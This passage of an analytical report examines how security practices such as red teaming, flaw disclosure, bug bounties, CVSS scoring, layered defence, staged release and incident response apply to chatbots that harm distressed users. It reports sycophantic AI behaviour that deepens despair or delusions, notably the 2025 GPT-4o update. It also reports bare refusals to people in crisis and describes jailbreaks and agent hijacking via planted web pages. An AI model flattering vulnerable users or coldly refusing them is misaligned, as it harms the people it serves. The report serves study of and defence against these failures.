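They estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these would raise it to about 20% and 21%. The kind of harm therefore mattered almost as much as the target model.

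Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks a red-teaming exercise covers is largely a design decision, and that nobody can interpret its results without knowing the instructions. If a company reports that red teaming found little psychological harm, that may be because it hardly asked testers to look for any. An important limitation of the experiment is that the attackers were models, all instructed to attack, so it does not show what testers would find if told to talk like a lonely teenager. But if small changes to attack instructions make this much difference, testers whose instructions mention only attackers are unlikely to find out much about harm to that teenager.

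### What to keep from security testing and what to add

Testers should remain independent of the product team. A team that wants its chatbot to be warm and popular has reasons not to look hard for harmful warmth, so someone else should write the scenarios and judge the replies. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. A company can also take reports from outsiders and reward them for finding failures.

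*Regression tests*, which check that an update has not brought back an old problem, are equally useful. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic red teaming partly for this reason. A company cannot assume that its next model will be safer. In Moore and colleagues' tests, the rate of delusion-related behaviours rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

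A chatbot's replies vary, so the company should run each test conversation many times and set a maximum failure rate for each kind of danger. If a dangerous reply occurred 1% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs all passed.

Security teams also expect somebody to fix what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, because a repair can create new risks. For a user in distress, the obvious new risk is that the chatbot will refuse to talk. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study, one of the fifteen harmful patterns consisted largely of Llama answering people in crisis with a bare refusal. A repair should pass only if the chatbot avoids the dangerous reply and still helps the user.

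Security teams will need clinicians for much of this testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can judge simple matters such as hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe relevant scenarios, acceptable and risky replies, and the harm that could follow. In the two simulated-user studies, people with psychological training checked some of the scenarios or personas, but no clinicians rated the replies. Rating replies would be a better use of clinicians' time, because the hardest part of the test is deciding when sympathy has become harmful.

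The tests should also include long conversations, and a judge should read each one in full. Reading hundreds of messages is slow and expensive, so a company might use a model to select suspicious conversations and have clinicians read those, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the model missed.

Finally, testers need to know how ordinary people use the product. *Reality Check* suggests combining red teaming with *field testing*, in which researchers observe regular use, to find out whether the failures that attackers provoke also occur without them. A company cannot ethically leave despairing teenagers with a chatbot it suspects is dangerous to see what happens. But it can study logs from people who consent, as Moore and colleagues did, and ask people who have recovered to help write the scenarios. Some failures will still appear only after release, so companies also consider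 monitoring live conversations, although this reduces users' privacy.

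## Reporting and scoring harmful behaviour

When a chatbot fails after release, the first person to notice may be a user, a parent or an independent researcher. They need a way to tell the company, which then has to judge how serious the problem is. Security engineers have well-established methods for both, but designed them for vulnerabilities.

### Reporting a vulnerability

The usual procedure is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a weakness in a product tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes the details. The delay gives customers a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn of the weakness. Following the procedure also helps researchers show that they acted in good faith, which can keep them out of legal trouble. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of researchers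 who found a way to extract ChatGPT's training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

Many vulnerabilities then receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue started in 1999 and managed by MITRE, a US nonprofit. Each entry has its own number, so a software supplier and a hospital can be sure they are discussing the same weakness. MITRE authorises other organisations to issue entries for particular products and settles disputes.

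The CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quote requires an exploitable weakness in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, and exploiting it must damage that component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The lonely teenager's case meets neither requirement, because nobody exploited a weakness and the damage was to the teenager. Their parents would therefore have no vulnerability to report to MITRE, even if they had months of alarming messages.

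AI also makes the procedure harder to follow. People usually reach a model through the company's servers, and the company can change it without telling them, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce the same behaviour a day later. The fix is also often less obvious than correcting a faulty line of code, because the company may have to retrain the model or change what it offers the model for.

### Reporting a flaw instead

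Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel procedure, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure*. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Behaviour can be a flaw even if there is no attacker and no damage to data, so the teenager's case could qualify, depending largely on what the company has written about its chatbot.

Many developers already publish *model cards*, documents that describe a model's uses and performance. Cattell and colleagues want companies to extend these cards to the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the company would state the system's purpose and give targets that outsiders can check. One of their examples is an image generator whose pictures are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Under "scope", the company would list the system's limits and known problems.

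If the company promised in the card that the chatbot would not deepen a user's distress, the teenager's parents could point to that promise, but if the card described only a homework assistant, the company could answer that users were not supposed to confide in it. Cattell and colleagues address this defence with a "common use" clause, which would require the company to add a use to the card once enough people use a general-purpose model that way. They leave the threshold open, suggesting a percentage of users or a number of deployments.

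A percentage threshold could exclude some of the people in most danger. A 1% threshold, for instance, would leave out the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who OpenAI estimates show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For dangerous uses, a company would do better to base the threshold on the severity of the possible harm.

The scope section creates another difficulty, because its main purpose is to exclude known problems that the company has no intention or ability to fix within a year. A company could write that its chatbot "may agree too readily with unhappy users" and then reject every report of that behaviour. The definition of a flaw also requires the behaviour to be unexpected, so a companion bot that keeps people talking, as its designers planned, may not count as flawed, however much harm it does.

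An independent panel would limit the company's power to reject reports. The reporter would submit examples of the model's behaviour, and the company would check whether they support the complaint and whether the behaviour breaches the card. If the company rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to the panel, which could examine confidential data that the company would not show the reporter. When a complaint concerned a common use missing from the card, the panel would consider how severe and widespread the harm was. It could then recommend a repair, a change to the card or temporary safeguards, or decide that the public should know.

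The panel is probably the most valuable part of the proposal for the teenager's parents, because without it the company would judge a complaint about its own product using data that only it can see. Cattell and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could serve as adjudicators, but they expect companies and reporters to settle most cases without them.

### Why one bad reply may prove nothing

Cattell and colleagues explain that users expect a spam filter to miss an occasional message, so a report of one miss is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. They would let a company reject a report on statistical grounds if its examples were a biased sample and a fair sample would not show a breach of the model card.

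Suppose a card states that at most 1 in 1,000 test conversations with distressed users contains a dangerous reply, and a researcher submits three conversations that do. If she ran 3,000 conversations to find them, her results are consistent with the card. If she ran only 20, the chance of finding three or more at the stated rate would be about one in a million, and the company should doubt its card. The three transcripts could be identical in both cases, so her report is much more useful if it includes the number of conversations she ran and how she chose her prompts.

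Some failures are so serious that a single example is enough evidence. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum from incidents a developer would never accept to patterns that appear only across billions of data points. A reply that urges a suicidal user to die belongs at the first end. If a chatbot agrees that school is pointless, that one reply means little, so the researcher would need to show that the chatbot gives such replies persistently or that they become dangerous as they accumulate.

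The parents have only one case, so they cannot show how often the chatbot treats other teenagers the same way. The company should not dismiss the complaint for that reason, because it holds the other teenagers' conversations.

Cattell and colleagues also want reporting systems to rerun submitted examples automatically and keep them as regression tests after a repair. This works well when one prompt produces one bad reply. Rerunning the teenager's case would require months of messages and any notes the chatbot kept, all of them about a distressed child. Testers would probably have to write a shorter, fictional version, which might not reproduce the failure.

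### One report for several organisations

Someone with good evidence may still not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. It found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to choose between them. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

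Their comparison includes two of OpenAI's channels. The security channel allowed public disclosure and had arrangements for coordinating with other organisations, but the channel for reporting harmful content had no such provisions. A researcher who discovered how to steal the teenager's conversations would therefore have had a better way to warn others than one who discovered that the conversations were dangerous.

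FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It covers flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, so a reporter does not have to decide first whether a problem counts as a security issue. The first questions classify the problem, and the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the report and handle it privately, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

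Sending one report to many recipients is useful because different companies' models can share a weakness. If several chatbots agree too readily with unhappy people, a researcher could warn all their makers together. Longpre and colleagues also define "flaw" more broadly than Cattell and colleagues do, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, a company could not rule out the teenager's case just by leaving it off a model card, although it could still argue about what its implicit policy was.

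FLARE-AI improves the delivery of reports, but it cannot make a company act on them. Any legal duty to act has to come from elsewhere. The form may also suit researchers better than families. The organisations consulted included AI companies, universities, security bodies and Thorn, a child-safety group, but no hospital or mental health charity. Security researchers tried the form on flaws they had already found. A trial with parents and former users would show whether people without technical training can complete it, and whether they find it too distressing to do so.

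### What Google and OpenAI pay for

Many companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for useful reports. The rules of these programmes show which problems a company thinks outsiders can describe precisely enough for its staff to fix.

Google (2023) extended its existing programme to AI products in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports in the first year and paid over $50,000 for them. About one in six led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider programme.

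Google excluded jailbreaks from the start and gave three reasons. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And a model may have an unlimited number of them, so Google may never remove them all. Google also said that reports are hard to check when a model varies its replies. If a bad reply doesn't reappear, staff cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake themselves, or the reply occurs only once in a hundred attempts.

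The first reason makes sense for protecting one customer from another, but when a chatbot's output harms a user, the injury happens in that user's own session. The teenager's chatbot never affected anyone else's account, so a programme that looks only for damage to other accounts would miss the harm to the teenager.

In October 2025 Google created a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developers did not want). Google told researchers that a vulnerability programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The programme does pay for attacks on Google's AI that have certain consequences, and its top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in Google's main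 products.

Google wants people to report bad content through each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the function records the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason for using the function, but it does not explain why Google could not also reward researchers who report through it. Feedback also depends on someone recognising that a reply is bad, and a teenager who finds the chatbot comforting has no reason to complain.

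OpenAI once took a similar position. In 2023, TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked researchers to submit these issues through a separate form and offered no bounty for them.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety rists that do not count as security vulnerabilities. This broadened what the company pays for, but the programme still centres on agents and attackers. The listed problems include third parties hijacking agents, agents taking harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and evasion of account restrictions. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme.

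To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. A planted web page that hijacks 10% of the agents that read it would not qualify, even though about 100 of every 1,000 visiting agents would obey the attacker. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, calls the requirement far too high. The post applies it to safety vulnerabilities in general, whereas OpenAI's announcement sets it only for hijacked agents. If OpenAI extended the rule to conversations with distressed users, the rule would exclude nearly every failure that matters, because a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply on one night in a hundred can still give one to most people who talk to it for long enough.

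OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside its list, case by case, if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The teenager's case would probably not meet both conditions, because the path to harm took months and making a model less agreeable may require retraining that affects every user. A narrower report might do better if it showed that the chatbot's saved notes made its replies gloomier in each new conversation, and that deleting them solved the problem. OpenAI would then have a specific flaw to fix.

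The rewards also favour security. Quinn, covering the launch for Digit, reported maximum rewards of $7,500 for safety reports and $100,000 for security reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI had increased its security rewards again. Researchers who need to earn a living therefore have a strong incentive to look for ways data could be stolen.

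OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. In July 2026 it doubled the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that defeats a whole set of biological safety tests (OpenAI, 2026). The company defined the challenge beforehand, so researchers and reviewers know what counts as success. It could run a similar programme for self-harm, using fictional conversations and having clinicians decide which replies are dangerous. This would not capture every harmful conversation, but it weakens the claim that content problems can never fit a bounty programme.

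However, a loosely defined programme would probably fail. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) reported in October that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google's main programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to the company's *Expanding Transparency*. An offer to pay for "upsetting replies" would attract many more reports, and each might take longer to judge than a claim about broken code.

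*Expanding Transparency* also announced that Google would automatically publish most reports that its main programme receives from December 2026 onwards and rewards with at least $10,000. This should help researchers learn from one another. But none of these announcements extends rewards to harm that arises in an ordinary conversation.

### Scoring an injury

After accepting a report, a company has to decide how urgently to act. Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 combines how much damage an attack does with how easy it is. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own area of responsibility, the formulas are:

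Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four values describe how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether it requires another person to act. The score is zero if the impact is zero. Otherwise it is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

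To score the teenager's chatbot, an engineer has to pretend there was an attack. It would come over the internet (0.85), be simple (0.77), need no special privileges (0.85) and require someone to take part (0.62). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The table shows the result, assuming no loss of confidentiality or availability.

| Loss of integrity | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
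|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.84 | 0.0 |
| Low | 1.41 | 2.84 | 4.3 |
| High | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |

The correct score is zero, because the chatbot's replies did not breach the triad. An engineer who found this absurd could classify the harmful replies as a loss of integrity and get a score of 4.3 or 6.5, but that score would measure damage to information, not the teenager's injury. A rude joke and an encouragement to suicide might both receive 4.3, since each is one unwanted reply.

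CVSS version 4.0 added a supplemental Safety metric that records whether exploiting a vulnerability could injure someone. Its categories come from an industrial safety standard and range from minor injuries to several deaths. This metric does not change the score. An organisation that uses the product can also choose a Safety value when it adjusts the score to its own circumstances, which can raise the score. Both options suit an infusion pump that a hacker might tamper with. However, both still depend on someone exploiting a vulnerability, and the injury categories are little help in rating harms such as a delusion or months of despair.

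Khlaaf's objection to ranking AI harms with such scores follows from her distinction between safety and security. CVSS mainly measures what a system's surroundings can do to it, while the teenager's case concerns what the system does to a person. If she is also right that engineers cannot yet quantify AI failures reliably, people could mistake a guess for a measurement because the score has a decimal place.

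CVSS may not work well even for attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, with CVSS and three other systems. The scores varied little across attacks, which makes them a poor guide to what to fix first. The researchers attribute this partly to scoring factors that measure technical damage, such as data breaches and service failures, whereas a jailbreak may only change what a model writes.

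The researchers had three language models do the scoring and then reviewed the models' reasoning. This weakens their evidence, because the models may have given similar scores due to shared tendencies. In a check on nine older vulnerabilities, the models' CVSS ratings exactly matched the official ones in seven cases, but the official ratings were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

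A company still has to decide which harmful behaviour to fix first. It could rank reports by how severe the injury might be, how often the behaviour occurs in tests, how many people encounter it, and how vulnerable those people are. Clinicians could grade severity in broad categories. The company should keep this ranking separate from CVSS, so that nobody mistakes a CVSS score of 0.0 for evidence that users are safe.

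### What the OWASP list and its incidents show

Many companies take their security priorities from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. Organisations use the list to decide which risks need a control or a test, so a danger missing from it may get neither.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the experts' ranking of risks with incident records. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that produces the list, though their analysis is not an official OWASP document. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate risks, or marked them out of scope if none fitted. The models marked 2,394 incidents (36%) out of scope.

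Most of the 2,394 out-of-scope incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, so they do not show that security specialists are ignoring more than a third of the harm that AI does to people. Only 342 of the 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. The other 6,297 came from the vulnerability databases. Even if all 342 were out of scope, the remaining 2,052 out-of-scope incidents, or 86%, came from the vulnerability databases. Lambros and Wilson obscure this by calling the out-of-scope incidents real AI harms and giving examples such as discriminatory hiring tools.

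Lambros and Wilson explain that the out-of-scope records got in because their search of the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords also found software that had nothing to do with language models. Most of these records therefore can't be read as injuries to users that security missed. They also don't show that such injuries are rare, since a vulnerability database would not normally record a case like the teenager's.

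The expert and incident rankings differ most on misinformation, which ranked second of the 20 risks by incidents and thirteenth by expert opinion. The incident ranking is uncertain here because it relies heavily on the AIAAIC records, and none of the 323 classifications that Lambros and Wilson checked by hand for accuracy came from those records. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes and political disinformation, which have little to do with a chatbot misleading its user.

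The official ranking gave the votes of about 29 practitioners three times the weight of the incident data. In the list that OWASP published in August 2026, Misinformation is among the last four of the ten entries, below risks such as prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. This order would be reasonable for a company worried mainly about attackers, but one that gives medical advice to the public should probably put misinformation much higher.

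Over-reliance had its own entry in OWASP's first list for language models in 2023. The 2025 edition treated it as part of Misinformation, and none of the ten entries in 2026 is named after it. The teenager's case does not fit well under Misinformation, which Lambros and Wilson describe as false or misleading output, because a chatbot can become a lonely person's only confidant without telling them anything untrue.

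## Design, release and incident controls that carry over

Once a company accepts that its chatbot has been deepening a teenager's despair, it has to decide what to change. Several of the controls that security engineers already use to limit damage can protect people as well as data. All of them need adapting, and some become much less effective when adapted.

### Layered defence

Security teams layer their controls so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a similar arrangement for users in distress. OpenAI trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to steer the person towards help. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, then blocked replies that broke the rules, with stronger protection for minors. ChatGPT also suggested taking a break in very long sessions.

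Suppose one layer misses 10% of dangerous replies and a second misses 20%. If the layers fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. They miss more than that if replies that get past the first layer are more likely than other dangerous replies to get past the second.

OpenAI's own statement gives reasons to doubt that. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. It also said that classifiers had let some content through because they underestimated its severity. OpenAI did not link this second problem to long conversations, but a link is plausible. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), all the companies it discusses have at least filters that respond to words or phrases in a single message,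 and such filters would miss despair that builds up over hundreds of mild messages.

Suppose, then, that a tenth of dangerous replies come late in long conversations, where the two layers miss 55% and 65%, and that the layers miss only 5% and 15% of the rest. Averaged over all dangerous replies, they still miss 10% and 20%, so a company that measured each layer separately would still calculate a combined miss rate of 2%. The true rate is 4.25% overall and about 36% in long conversations like the teenager's. If the second layer missed everything the first one missed, the combined rate would be 10%, the same as with the first layer alone. The company should therefore measure the layers together, on long conversations.

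In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much one layer, the model itself, weakens when signs of distress emerge gradually. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and gives five hints of trouble, such as not sleeping well. The hints either all come in the twenty-first message or are spread over the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how firmly a chatbot ought to respond.

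GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. Models from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta met it in 3% to 6% of conversations with the hints spread out. The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the hints were spread out.

Despite the 3% result, GPT-5.5 did at least suggest getting support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out hints. It usually noticed something but responded too weakly. A Claude model graded the replies and might have favoured other Claude models, although its grades closely matched one researcher's on a sample of 80. Peart and colleagues tested models without the classifiers and memory of a finished product, so they could not show how often several layers fail together.

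OpenAI has reported progress since its 2025 statement. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many users showed signs of distress, OpenAI said its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It gave no starting point, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

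By October 2026, the company claimed that newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These rates are per response, so even at 99%, a conversation with 50 equally difficult replies would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one that violated the policies, if failures were independent.

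These figures can be accurate even though GPT-5.5 did so badly in Peart and colleagues' tests, because OpenAI's work in May concentrated on acute danger and none of the hints in the nine scenarios amounted to a stated crisis. The teenager's messages did not state a crisis for most of those months either.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access it needs, which limits what a hacker can reach by taking over an account. In the teenager's case, the company would restrict the chatbot, because a homework assistant can help with algebra without remembering last month's conversations about loneliness, playing a devoted friend, or sending messages on the user's behalf.

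There is little evidence on how much such limits reduce harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Forgetting can also be dangerous. A chatbot with no record of a suicidal remark last week may fail to detect the risk when the same person asks for help with a goodbye letter today.

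OpenAI's solution, described in May 2026, is a narrower kind of memory in which a separate model writes short factual notes called safety summaries. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI reported that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but again gave no baseline. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. A note that wrongly described someone as suicidal could make the chatbot needlessly guarded with them until the note expired.

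Companies also restrict what a chatbot may do with minors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The model did better than its predecessor in all six test categories for this age group, including self-harm and emotional reliance. A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

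Even perfect limits for minors would leave out many people at risk. Three of the five people whose deaths are cited in the plaintiffs' request to coordinate the California lawsuits were adults. A company could let adults choose similar limits, or apply them automatically when a conversation turns to despair, but some adults would resent having limits imposed on them.

### Safe defaults

When a security control breaks or gives no clear result, engineers often want it to *fail closed*, which means denying access until someone fixes the problem. A bank customer locked out of their account may be annoyed, but the money is still there. Other systems should *fail open*. For example, an electrically locked fire exit should unlock in a power cut.

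It is unclear which way a chatbot should fail. Suppose the teenager writes that they can't go on, and the chatbot answers that it is unable to discuss this. The company has avoided a dangerous reply, but the teenager has been turned away by the only listener they trust. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues counted bare refusals to people in crisis among their patterns of harmful replies. Peart and colleagues cite research on women who withdrew from seeking further help after family doctors responded dismissively or judgmentally. That research concerned human doctors, so it is only suggestive, but a teenager refused by a chatbot might also stop seeking help.

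The company can largely avoid the dilemma by treating the content and the conversation separately. Controls that block self-harm instructions or agreement that life is hopeless should fail closed, but the conversation should stay open. OpenAI uses a similar training method called *safe completions*, in which the model helps as far as it safely can, perhaps with a partial or general answer. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

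If the classifier stops working altogether, the chatbot could fall back on a fixed message that clinicians wrote in advance. The message would say that something had gone wrong and how to reach a person straight away. This is much worse than a good reply, but better than an error message.

Ending a conversation is easier to defend when the danger is to others than to the user. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could close conversations in which the user seems obsessed with violence and might temporarily suspend accounts after several such conversations, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*. Someone planning an attack would lose possible help with it. Applying the same rule to suicidal users would cut them off just after they had admitted to being in danger.

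### Staged release and the GPT-4o rollback

Software companies often release an update to a few users first, check for problems, and expand the release only if they find none. If problems appear later, they can *roll back* to the previous version. A staged release limits how many customers a new vulnerability exposes to attackers. It would also limit how many lonely teenagers talk to a chatbot that has become too agreeable, provided the company notices the change in time, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

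The update changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so rewarding the replies they liked probably made the problem worse.

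OpenAI's automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour had generally shown good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update.

The warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some of whom were concerned about its tone, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, though OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' concerns when users liked it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

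The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode.

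OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

Users complain about an outage, however, whereas the small group that tried OpenAI's update in the first stage of its release approved of it. Many people enjoy sycophancy, so measuring their approval will not reveal the fault. A short trial would also miss harm that takes months to develop. Staged release can protect the teenager only if someone checks for harmful agreement at each stage, for instance by having clinicians read a sample of long conversations from volunteers.

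A rollback is also only as good as the version it restores, which in this case was an earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI tried to retire the whole model that August, restored it for paying users after a backlash, and withdrew it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI's public reason was that few people still used it. Officials had also said in meetings that its potential for harm was hard to contain, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*.

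Withdrawing GPT-4o also hurt people. In an article that Mint republished, The Wall Street Journal interviewed a man who says the model talked him out of suicide, and who cried when he learned it was being withdrawn. Security engineers seldom have to worry about causing this kind of distress when they replace an old version of a program.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that an experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

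This was better evidence than in 2025, because the company counted bad replies instead of satisfied users. It also told the public about the poor result. But undesirable replies to suicidal users are rare, so an experiment has to be very large to rule out an increase. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the promise to let poor results block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Incident response for a person

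Security teams prepare for prevention to fail. Their plans usually include detection, containment, recovery and review, each of which has a counterpart when a person is harmed.

| Stage | After a data breach | After a chatbot has harmed a user |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff notice an intruder or missing data | Someone recognises that the user is in danger and that the chatbot is making things worse |
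| Containment | Engineers disable the stolen account and isolate affected machines | The company stops the harmful replies without abandoning the user |
| Recovery | Engineers restore systems and data from backups | The user gets help and regains their health and their relationships |
| Review | Investigators find out how the intruder got in | Engineers and clinicians find out why the chatbot behaved as it did and why nobody stepped in sooner |

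Detecting that someone is in danger may depend on a parent as much as on software. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has internal procedures for concerns that reach it outside its automated checks, such as reports from users or third parties, and uses them to assess how specific and imminent a risk of suicide is. The teenager's parents need something like this, because a vulnerability report starts with a fault in a product rather than a person in danger.

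To contain an incident, the company could switch off a harmful persona or delete the notes that make each new conversation gloomier. It could also let the user keep talking but with a safer model, as OpenAI was doing for sensitive conversations by October 2025. If a recent update caused the problem, the company should also roll it back for everyone else.

The comparison with a data breach fails at recovery, because the company cannot restore the teenager's earlier state from a backup. It can delete the chatbot's notes in seconds, but the teenager will still believe that people let you down, and may have lost friends. The Decoder reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected roughly 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Its founder said many were "still in their delusion" even as OpenAI was withdrawing the model.

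Recovery may take years and will depend mostly on doctors, relatives and friends. The company can help by preserving the conversations for the user and their doctor, explaining plainly which replies were wrong, and not withdrawing the chatbot abruptly from someone who depends on it. It should not close the incident just because engineers have fixed the model. A sensible plan would have separate end points for the product and the person, with a clinician deciding when the company has done what it can for the person.

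Incident reviews also need to cover harm to people. In its post-mortem, OpenAI explained in unusual detail how it trained and released the GPT-4o update, but it did not report what happened to anyone who used the model in the few days it was available.

### Controls that do little here

Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the teenager's messages, but the harm comes from the chatbot's replies, which the teenager still sees. Firewalls and intrusion detection are aimed at intruders, not at users like the teenager. The company still needs these controls because a leak of the conversations could be devastating, but even perfect ones would not change the chatbot's replies.

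One-off patching is only slightly more useful. A corrected line of code stays correct until someone changes it, but a chatbot's agreeableness comes from its training and can appear in endless wordings, so blocking one bad sentence leaves the tendency intact. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's instructions, the nearest thing to a patch, reduced much of the harm, but the company still had to replace the model. The next model may also bring the problem back, as the self-harm results for GPT-5.6 suggest.

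### Results that developers and outsiders have published

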